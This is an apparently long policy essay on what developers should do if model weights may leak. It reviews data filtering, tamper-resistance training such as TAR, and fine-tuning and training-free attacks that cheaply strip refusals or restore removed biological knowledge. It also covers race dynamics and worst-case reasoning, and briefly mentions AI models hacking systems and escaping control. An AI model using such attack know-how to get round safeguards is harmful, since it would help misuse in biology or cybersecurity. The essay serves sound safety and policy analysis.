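
A developer that can't rule out a leak can still limit what a thief would gain from one. Under the escape premise, protection has to be built into the weights because they may get out, but much of the protection for the leading closed models is outside the weights.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners who defend critical software. The two models have the same weights, and Fable 5 differs only in its additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards, like monitoring and account bans, are not part of the weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. Anthropic released the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same way in September, according to their *System Card* (2026).

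Trained refusals remain in a model whose weights leak, but an attacker can easily remove them. Most "unlearning", in which a developer adjusts a finished model to suppress what it has learned about a subject, is also easy to undo, because the knowledge is usually still there and a little fine-tuning brings it back. To make protection last longer, researchers have mainly tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start and training the model to resist later changes.

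### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, carried out the most thorough public test of the first method. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design but different training data. The filtering worked as follows:

1. Another language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats.
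2. A program searched every training document for those terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two.
3. Under the stronger filter, the program discarded all the rest, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.
4. Under the weaker filter, a small classifier reread the flagged documents in the final phase and restored the ones it judged harmless.

The filtered models went through the remaining text slightly more than once, so that they trained on as much text as the unfiltered model. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

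O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, after removing those that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test that didn't show the choices together. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But these were small models, and such tests wouldn't necessarily show how much less useful filtering had made them to a working virologist.

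The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Earlier methods had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

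Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

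How much this matters depends on who has the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without AI. But a model that can answer questions about the paper still helps a novice more than the paper alone.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps is not many, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of these attacks would cost about $50 in computing time. The data may be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think a good set of dangerous training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

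Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences. This made the largest models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but they remained about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are free in public databases, restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known biological models, also left viral data out of their training sets.

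Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. Of the two, only controlling access to the data would still help after someone has stolen the weights.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the effects of filtering last longer. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took 20 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone. Performance in biology fell less than in medicine, but more than in other subjects.

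| Experiment | What the researchers left out | Further training in the attack | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Text on threat-related biology | About 300 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone, 1 billion parameters | Medical text | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% |
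| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression, 1 billion parameters | Medical text | 2.1 million tokens | 0.01% |

These results are not directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions while the others mostly measured how well a model predicted text or proteins. But every attack required less than half a percent of the original training. Filtering can stop a thief who lacks the skill or the data, but not a well-equipped laboratory or a government. A government is also the thief most likely to get past a frontier developer's security.

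Larger models may be harder to restore. In both the protein models and the suppressed medical ones, restoration took more resources as model size increased. O'Brien nevertheless expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable. Both can be true because a larger gap in a model's knowledge may take longer to fill by fine-tuning, while a model that reasons better makes better use of any text an attacker supplies.

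### Training a model to resist alteration

The second method leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make its refusals hard to remove. The best-known version is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how it works. In each round, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for harm, and measures how harmful the result is. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would produce a less harmful model. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimize

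average over attacks of H(attack(θ)) + w·R(θ),

where H measures the harmfulness of the attacked model, R measures the loss of ordinary ability, and w sets how much that loss counts. The weakness is in the first term, because the developer can only practice against attacks it has thought of.

This approach has mostly done badly in independent tests. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. They pushed every model above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

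TAR lowered the worst result for one Llama model from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the protected model scored only about 0.18 on the general test even before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A company would be unlikely to sell a model this damaged, and a thief would have less reason to steal it.

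Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with few training steps and little harmful data. Some defenses, once tuned for this attack, reduced its effect considerably. Such methods may therefore help when a customer weakens a model's refusals by accident, even though they don't stop a determined attacker.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM, a 2025 method meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability, against two simple, well-known techniques that involve no further training. Attacks on the protected models had mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, but these techniques raised the rate to between 16% and 96%. TAR held up better than SEAM. Both methods were designed to stop a model from learning harmful behavior, but the models already contained the relevant knowledge from their original training. The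 main advantage of filtering is that it leaves much less of this knowledge for such techniques to bring out.

### What companies do, and the reasons they give

Most frontier developers do some basic filtering of their training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Few explain what they remove or how well the filtering works. Stella Biderman, who came up with the idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about it.

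In an experiment published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The resulting model scored 30.8% on questions about these weapons, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the score above chance by about a third. Other abilities did not fall significantly. The researchers presented filtering as a protection against misuse, not theft, and did not test whether the effect would survive fine-tuning, leaving that to future work.

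OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, especially for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to company documentation quoted by Fortune. The filtering made little difference in the company's own tests. For its closed GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes filters for personal information and classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. Some developers do not yet filter for weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work.

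When these companies explain their reasons, they mostly write about people misusing a model through its normal interface. This makes commercial sense, because misuse happens every day and a theft may never happen. The design rule has more influence on policy for open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the European Union's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of these models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because monitoring is so difficult afterwards. O'Brien worries that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution when it is only a partial one.

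### Whether the protection is worth its cost

The earlier example of removing texts on pathogens ignored the cost to legitimate users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that filtering costs a company $1 million to carry out and makes the model worth $6 million less to biologists, doctors and students. There is a 2% chance that somebody will steal the model before others catch up. Filtering would reduce the harm from a theft by $200 million if the thief couldn't restore the missing knowledge, but half of the likely thieves could. The filter therefore prevents 2% × 50% × $200 million, or $2 million, of expected harm from theft, which doesn't justify its $7 million cost.

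If the filter also prevents $6 million of harm from customers who get around the model's refusals, the total benefit is $8 million, and the company should use it. Filtering is better suited to this second problem than to leaks. The filter's two main weaknesses matter less while the weights stay on the company's servers, because customers usually can't fine-tune the model freely and the developer can watch for dangerous text in prompts.

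A company that treated theft as certain would expect the filter to prevent $100 million of harm from theft alone. It would then accept costs of up to $106 million, perhaps by removing most of biology from the training data. Even a modest leak rate justifies some filtering, but assuming that escape is certain could lead a company to remove far too much data.

Developers can limit how much the missing knowledge hinders legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted customers a database of the missing material, which the model could consult when answering them. The model's ability to use material it wasn't trained on, which helps attackers, would then also help a vaccine researcher. The company would have to guard the database as well, since a thief who stole it along with the model would have the missing material too. With open-weight models, a hospital or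 university could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning as cheaply as an attacker could.

Better sorting of training data would also help. A filter that works on whole documents discards useful text along with the dangerous parts, or misses dangerous material if it is cautious about what it removes. Removing only single words or word fragments saves some of the useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, in which training confines what a model learns about a subject to particular parameters that the developer can later erase.

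Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed this idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by adding a small module to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology. The virology module always learns from virology text during training, while the rest of the model learns from it only part of the time. Deleting the module then removes most of what the model learned about the subject. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as filtering and was about as resistant to a small fine-tuning attack. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of subjects, which would otherwise require separate models. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

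If every server holds the complete model with the virology module switched off, a thief who copies the file can switch it back on. To guard against this, the company would have to delete the module from most copies and keep it on a few well-guarded machines. But like adapters, the modules are easier to smuggle out than a whole model.

Developers have to decide on data filtering before they train a model, often long before they know how capable it will be. They can't add the same protection later without starting again. But filtering also covers copies that outside safeguards don't, such as a test version without refusals or an internal model that the company never releases. A test version loses this protection only if testers teach it the missing material.

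### Why it suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on specific facts that appear in a small share of the training text. Much of the knowledge behind biological weapons is like this. A model can lack many details about dangerous viruses and still write letters, prove theorems and program. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much less well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviors.

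Hacking is harder to separate from useful work. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, work out what it does and notice where it could go wrong. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs. A developer could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but removing the ability to understand software would ruin one of the model's most valuable uses. Models also learn much of their hacking skill through practice, rather than from documents a filter could remove.

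Even perfect separation would hurt defenders, who need to find the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI therefore aims its safeguards at "making malicious use at scale harder" while still supporting everyday security work, but these safeguards don't apply to a stolen copy of the model.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they made removable, with results similar to those for virology. But they used research papers on cybersecurity and measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could break into a computer. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, and hacking is a likely example. A company worried that a stolen model will be used for hacking can therefore build little protection into the weights and depends mainly on preventing the theft.

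## Opposite conclusions from one premise, and when to use it

People who expect AI models to get out disagree about what to do. Some would try to prevent theft, while others would publish the weights because they expect rivals to get them anyway. Others would not train the model at all, or would use the time before it spreads to prepare hospitals, power companies and software makers. They all start from much the same forecast, so the forecast alone can't settle the disagreement, and each conclusion needs at least one more premise.

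### Publish, because rivals will steal it anyway

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay defending the release of its Llama models. He argued that keeping models closed would fail because Chinese spies are skilled and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop them from stealing the weights. Closing models, he wrote, would hurt only America and its allies. If all models were closed, he expected the leading ones to end up with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses missed out.

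Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal the technology, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". This doesn't quite answer Zuckerberg, because if China were certain to steal the model, giving it to China would do no extra harm. The real weakness in Zuckerberg's argument is that publishing a model gives it to everyone, not only China. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the people who would misuse a published model are the same people who would have stolen a closed one.

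Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks a state is unlikely to publish a model it has stolen, because its diplomatic relations would suffer once the theft became known. The developer could prove that the model was its own, for instance by training it beforehand to react to a secret passphrase. The hypothetical test model from the earlier calculations would do $200 million of harm in the hands of one state and $1 billion if it became public, and it had about a 1% chance of becoming public before others caught up. Even if the state were certain to steal it, the expected harm would be about $210 million, whereas publishing it would raise that to at least $1 billion.

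On criminals, Zuckerberg wrote that as long as everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can keep smaller bad actors in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that not all large actors are benevolent. Miotti added that an attacker has to get lucky only once, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment takes years to deploy. Whoever is right, Zuckerberg's point about criminals doesn't depend on theft, because if strong defenders can always contain weak attackers, publishing is safe even when nobody can steal the model. The theft argument addresses only the objection that publishing hands the technology to China, and it does so well only if China would otherwise steal the model before building its own.

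Zuckerberg's position has since changed. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he said that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. On 10 August 2026 he published another essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which again supports open models but no longer argues that rivals will steal closed ones. He now says that innovations are "quickly copied and absorbed within months", which is a claim about reproduction rather than theft. He also calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and wants to keep the chip export controls that slow foreign developers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company loses little by being open, since publishing a leading model gives up such an advantage at once.

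Meta may have had less to give up than its competitors. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, alongside the essay, and said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

The main argument of the 2026 essay is about the balance of power. Zuckerberg writes that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, all systems would become more secure. He considers the most dangerous scenario to be leading companies "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". The argument holds only if defenders gain at least as much from wide access as attackers do, and gain it soon enough. For software, that depends on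 how quickly repairs reach users. For biology, Zuckerberg looks to governments for protection instead. He wants them to control dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster.

### Do not train it, guard it, or prepare for it

Few people say outright that developers should not make a model because it will leak. Peter Jordan comes close in an Effective Altruism Forum post about whether better security at AI companies could make things worse. Jordan suggests that where security is obviously poor, companies may see more clearly that people will misuse dangerous capabilities, which "therefore shouldn't be created". This is one hedged sentence in a postscript. Barnett develops the argument more fully in making the case for a treaty against training catastrophically dangerous models.

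Both depend on the premise that not training the model keeps its abilities out of the world. A single company whose closest rivals are a few months behind can't assume this, because holding back would mostly change who builds the model first. Barnett avoids this problem by addressing governments, which could in principle stop everyone from building it.

Other calls for restraint don't depend on leaks. After Zuckerberg's 2026 essay, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) report that Aguirre pointed to recent hacks by AI models, including one of Meta's, and asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far smarter. If Aguirre is right, developers should hold back even if no one ever steals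 the weights.

People who put security first draw a milder conclusion. METR compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the product. RAND said in 2024 that sufficient security might require investment "starting today" and well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. The milder conclusion requires the extra premise that security can work in time and at a bearable cost.

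Brundage defends that premise against people he calls "security doomers". They think AI companies can't stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their systems, or could do so only by slowing research so much that it isn't worth it. He concedes that states are willing to spend heavily, since the Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. He also concedes that a company whose security rules halved the speed of its research would lose to its competitors.

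Brundage would give up protecting many research secrets and concentrate on protecting the weights very well, since they are much harder to smuggle out and hardly anyone needs direct access to them, even inside the company. He points out that thieves have not stolen nuclear weapons and used them on New York, and that companies routinely protect the private keys behind secure websites, some of which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

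Neither comparison is exact. A nuclear weapon sits in storage, while a popular model runs all day on thousands of chips, and a private key is tiny compared with a model's weights. Brundage also relies partly on confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. By all accounts, this could not yet handle full-size commercial models when he wrote in 2025. But he only wants stealing the weights to cost much more than recreating them, which is a more modest target than perfect secrecy. Once it does, a sensible rival builds its own model, and the forecast that the weights will be stolen no longer matters. The target also gets easier to reach for any given model over time, because recreating the model becomes cheaper.

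AI Lab Watch estimates, though, that a company needs at least a couple of years to reach the highest level of security, so the work has to start before a dangerous model arrives. The site also argues that developers need to coordinate, because a company that did this alone would fall behind.

The last group would prepare society for the model's arrival. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed the "adaptation buffer", the limited time between when people learn what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and when bad actors can do it. She reasons that training the best model of the day gets more expensive, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets much cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years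 later.

A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced AI can watch a small number of enormous data centers. If it wants to stop everyone from getting a model that helps a novice make smallpox, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in its soil.

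Toner would use the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help infrastructure companies rework their security, among other things. She says these are sketches by a non-expert. Governments and companies can also lengthen the buffer by delaying the date when the ability becomes widely available, or by forecasting that date further in advance so that preparation starts sooner. Toner favors short delays, including the existing practice in which open models follow private ones by months or years, but she opposes trying to prevent the spread forever.

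Toner's conclusion depends on defenders finishing enough of this work before the buffer runs out. She says she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. Society has no experience of adapting to an AI that escapes human control, so a period of preparation may not help much in that case.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case, describing adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on adaptation in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. A strategy that depends on a single chokepoint could also fail suddenly if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

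They acknowledge that preparation is difficult. An executive can restrict a few companies with one order, but preparation takes money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government has a poor record on that kind of work. This is the weakest point in the case for preparing. A six-month buffer is of little use if the responsible agencies need a year to agree on a plan. Still, vaccines and repaired software help whether an ability spreads through theft, publication or a rival's own research, so preparation depends less than the other responses on an accurate forecast of leaks.

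Zuckerberg's 2026 essay proposes using this time to repair critical systems. Developers would give the US government unfinished versions of new models so that officials could start the repairs before a release. Defenders would gain months, but the government would also hold copies, which would give thieves more places to steal them from.

### What the belief does to security budgets and races

Expecting a model to be stolen may make the theft more likely. If escape is certain, security spending looks worthless, but a company that cuts it makes the weights easier for everyone to steal. Defenses that fail against a leading state may still keep out a criminal gang, and there is usually less harm when fewer groups have the weights.

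Spending on security protects against sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart argues that this matters even if China catches up and publishes most of its models anyway. Once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, evenly matched rivals have strong reasons to interfere with each other's models. An intruder with nothing to gain by copying a model could still corrupt its training data, so a company that neglected security because its secrets were worthless would be vulnerable.

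The effect on races is harder to work out. Jordan's post compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, no company or country would profit from training one, so hardly anyone would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever finished first could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a huge incentive to race. On this view, better security makes racing more attractive.

A simple game helps to test the claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use it in *Against racing to AGI* to describe the case for racing, which they reject. Two countries each decide whether to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The table gives one country's payoff.

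| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives each country a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful.

Theft can be added to this game. Suppose that a country that holds back while the other races has a chance s of stealing the winner's model, and that both then get 2, as if both had raced. Racing alone is now worth

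4(1 − s) + 2s = 4 − 2s.

If s is above one half, this is less than 3, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. But a country that expects its rival to race gets 2s by waiting to steal and 2 by racing, so it should still race unless theft is certain. With these payoffs, easy theft makes an agreement to hold back more stable but doesn't end a race that has already begun.

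Jordan's stronger conclusion follows if thieves do better than racers because they save the cost of training. If a successful thief gets 3, waiting while the rival races is worth 3s, which is more than the 2 from racing when s is above two-thirds. Each country then does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so nobody trains the model.

In reality, many investors were paying. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI, which puzzled Jordan. Investors may have thought theft less likely than Jordan did. Another possible explanation is that a developer keeps most of the commercial value of its model after a theft. Banerjee argues that a state like Russia couldn't sell access to a stolen model at a competitive price, since it lacks the chips and the scale. A spy agency with a copy of the weights would not take away OpenAI's customers. The argument that theft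 discourages racing is therefore more plausible for governments that want a military lead than for companies that want revenue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the argument to governments, treating theft as one way the winner of a race could lose its lead.

The most serious reply is that a stolen model may let the thief overtake the leader, not just catch up. If a company had an unreleased model that made its AI research five times as fast, a country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, and Banerjee thinks this would make it far easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader. In the game, the thief might then get 4 rather than 2 or 3. Fear of that outcome could make the leader hurry and cut its safety tests short. Easy theft may therefore reduce the number of racers but make the remaining ones more reckless.

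Theft also can't discourage people from racing unless they expect it, and they may not. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in every game. Players usually stole in secret, and their victims often learned only near the end that all their earlier successes might have been for nothing. The games don't show how often states would steal a model, but they illustrate how a race can go on at full speed while theft is easy.

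None of this is a good reason to leave weights unguarded. Doing so might reduce racing, but it would also give easier access to anyone who wants to misuse the model. Jordan set misuse aside to keep the post short and accepted that the case for security is much stronger for people who worry about misuse.

### The inconsistency objection

A company might tell regulators that its new model is safe to sell because it filters dangerous requests and keeps criminals from copying the weights. The same company might then reject a safety experiment because the altered test model would be sure to get out. The same defenses would protect both models. If they are good enough for a model that is on sale for a year, they should be good enough for a copy that ten researchers use for two weeks. If escape is certain, the commercial model will get out too, which is a much bigger problem than the experiment.

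The company might reply that it has different attackers in mind. Anthropic, for example, says its protections should stop most criminals but not a state that specifically targets the company. A company can consistently rely on access controls against criminals while expecting that a determined state would get through.

But a company that gives that reply has to weigh the experiment against the harm that one state would do with the altered model, rather than the harm of a public release. The experiment adds even less harm if the company already has the ordinary version on its servers, because a state that can steal a model can also afford the fine-tuning that removes its refusals. It would gain little by stealing the altered copy instead.

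The two groups of attackers also partly overlap. AI Lab Watch points out that many outsiders can get into a company by hacking one of its employees. A company that doesn't claim to stop insiders therefore has less reason to be confident that it can stop criminals, and its safety case for the product may be weaker than it looks.

A second possible reply is that the safety case for a product may have to hold only until the next model replaces it, while an experiment may produce something that lasts for decades, such as an attack method that employees remember when they change jobs. This is a fair reason for caution about methods. But it supports less caution about the test model than about the product, because a copy that researchers delete after two weeks is exposed for a shorter time.

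An outside critic who never believed the company's safety case can consistently expect the test model to escape, but should then object at least as strongly to the product. The company can avoid contradicting itself by naming the attacker, the period and the harm whenever it estimates the chance of an escape, and by using the same estimate wherever those three are the same. It would be equally inconsistent to call escape preventable when defending a powerful internal model and inevitable when asking to loosen a safeguard.

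### Planning for the worst case or weighing the odds

A worst-case planner picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who goes by probability picks the option with the best average outcome, weighting each outcome by its chance. The escape premise looks like worst-case planning, but people often apply it to only one option, imagining the worst result of making an artifact and forgetting the worst result of not making it.

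Four decisions show where the methods agree and where they part. All the figures are invented.

**Adding a cheap safeguard.** A company could spend $1 million to remove a small set of detailed weapons instructions from its training data, which would reduce the harm from an escape by $100 million. With a 4.9% chance of an escape before others catch up, the removal would prevent $4.9 million in harm on average. It is therefore worth its cost whether the company assumes an escape or weights the harm by its probability. The two methods would disagree only if the removal cost between $4.9 million and $100 million.

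**Training a small test model.** Researchers want to train a small public model for a dangerous skill, measure it and delete it after two weeks. The result is worth $5 million, and an escape would do $20 million of harm. At a leak rate of 0.1 a year, the expected harm is about $77,000, so they should go ahead. A critic who assumes escape would cancel the work. But suppose the test might reveal a flaw that would otherwise cause $100 million of harm after release. Then the worst case is worse without the test than with it, and a consistent worst-case planner would train the model too.

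**Training a far stronger model.** This model is worth $20 billion to its developer and would do $500 billion of harm if it escaped during the year before others caught up. At a leak rate of 0.2, the chance of that is 18% and the expected harm is about $91 billion, so the developer should not train it under either method. If it spends $5 billion on better security, the remaining benefit is $15 billion, and training pays only if the chance of escape is below 3%. That requires a leak rate of about 0.03 a year or less. The industry's record without a confirmed theft is too short to establish this. The developer would need direct evidence, such as the results of long, well-funded attempts by hired experts to steal the weights. (Abstaining has a bad worst case as well, if a less careful rival builds the model first.)

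In a hypothetical case, researchers have found a way to make several companies' models ignore their safeguards. If they publish it today, criminals will do $30 million of harm before the companies respond. If they tell the companies first and publish after 90 days, the companies can fix the problem, but there is a 10% chance that somebody else finds the attack in the meantime and does the same harm. Waiting reduces the expected harm from $30 million to $3 million. But the worst outcome is the same either way, so strict worst-case planning gives no reason to take this obvious precaution, even though it sounds like the more cautious method.

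Worst-case planning is most useful when nobody can estimate the odds and the world could not recover from a mistake. It also helps in choosing precautions that impose little burden. It is a poor general reason for stopping things. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right, but say that it needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm does, particularly when a less restrictive measure would work. That seems correct for research, because an unsupported claim that something might leak could be used to stop almost any experiment, including the ones that would have shown which models are dangerous.

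### Five questions to ask before assuming escape

Each of the four decisions turned on a few facts about the artifact, which suggest five questions.

1. **Is the precaution cheap?** If it is, the developer should take it without a long argument about the leak rate. A precaution that would be worth its cost at the lowest plausible rate is worth it at every higher one.
2. **Is the harm irreversible?** Nobody can recall published weights, but the harm they do may still be limited. A leaked set of test questions spoils a test, while a leaked model that helps someone start a pandemic could kill millions. For harm of that second kind, a favorable average is not enough, and the developer should want a wide margin of safety.
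3. **Would others supply it soon?** If so, a leak mainly changes the date, though the extra months can still matter if defenders need them.
4. **Who would hold it?** Theft by a state, a leak to everyone and a secret that stays in a former employee's memory do different kinds of harm, and different defenses stop them.
5. **What is lost by abstaining?** The answer may be profit, but it may also be a warning, a repaired flaw or a better safeguard.

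| Question | Cheap safeguard | Small test model | Far stronger model | Publishing an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the precaution cheap? | Yes | Yes, a small team and quick deletion | No, security costs billions and takes years | Yes, 90 days' notice |
| Is the harm irreversible? | It may be | Usually not | Quite possibly | Often not, if companies can fix the flaw |
| Would others supply it soon? | Matters little | Usually, by altering a public model | Perhaps not for a year | Often |
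| Who would hold it? | Matters little | Probably nobody outside | Most likely a state | Everyone |
| What is lost by abstaining? | Protection worth more than its price | Early knowledge of a flaw | Large benefits, perhaps the lead | A warning to other defenders |
| Reasonable choice | Add it | Train it, then delete it | Wait for direct evidence of security | Tell the companies first |

Escape is certain only in the last column, because the researchers cause it themselves. For the far stronger model, escape is a sensible starting assumption that the developer should have to disprove. For the small test model, the same assumption is a bad estimate.

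Strong security needs to pass the same test, because it is usually burdensome, and much of the burden falls on safety research. People who study how a model might deceive its overseers, or who test whether monitoring would catch it, need to run many experiments on the strongest models. Under strict rules they wait for approval, can't use some tools, and hear less about what other teams have found. Brundage notes that when a company divides up its information, fewer people look at each problem. If such rules take up a quarter of the time of a team of 20 safety researchers, the company loses five researcher-years every year.

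Better tools could recover part of that loss. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to fund software that lets employees question and fine-tune a model without being able to copy its weights, which would be enough for many experiments. It would help less with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because researchers in that field often need to export large amounts of data from inside the model, and this data is hard to tell apart from a piece of the weights. They may have to work inside the secure network. A developer can spare other employees these restrictions by reserving the strictest rules for its most dangerous models. A small altered copy of a public model, which any outsider could recreate, needs less protection than the company's best unreleased model.
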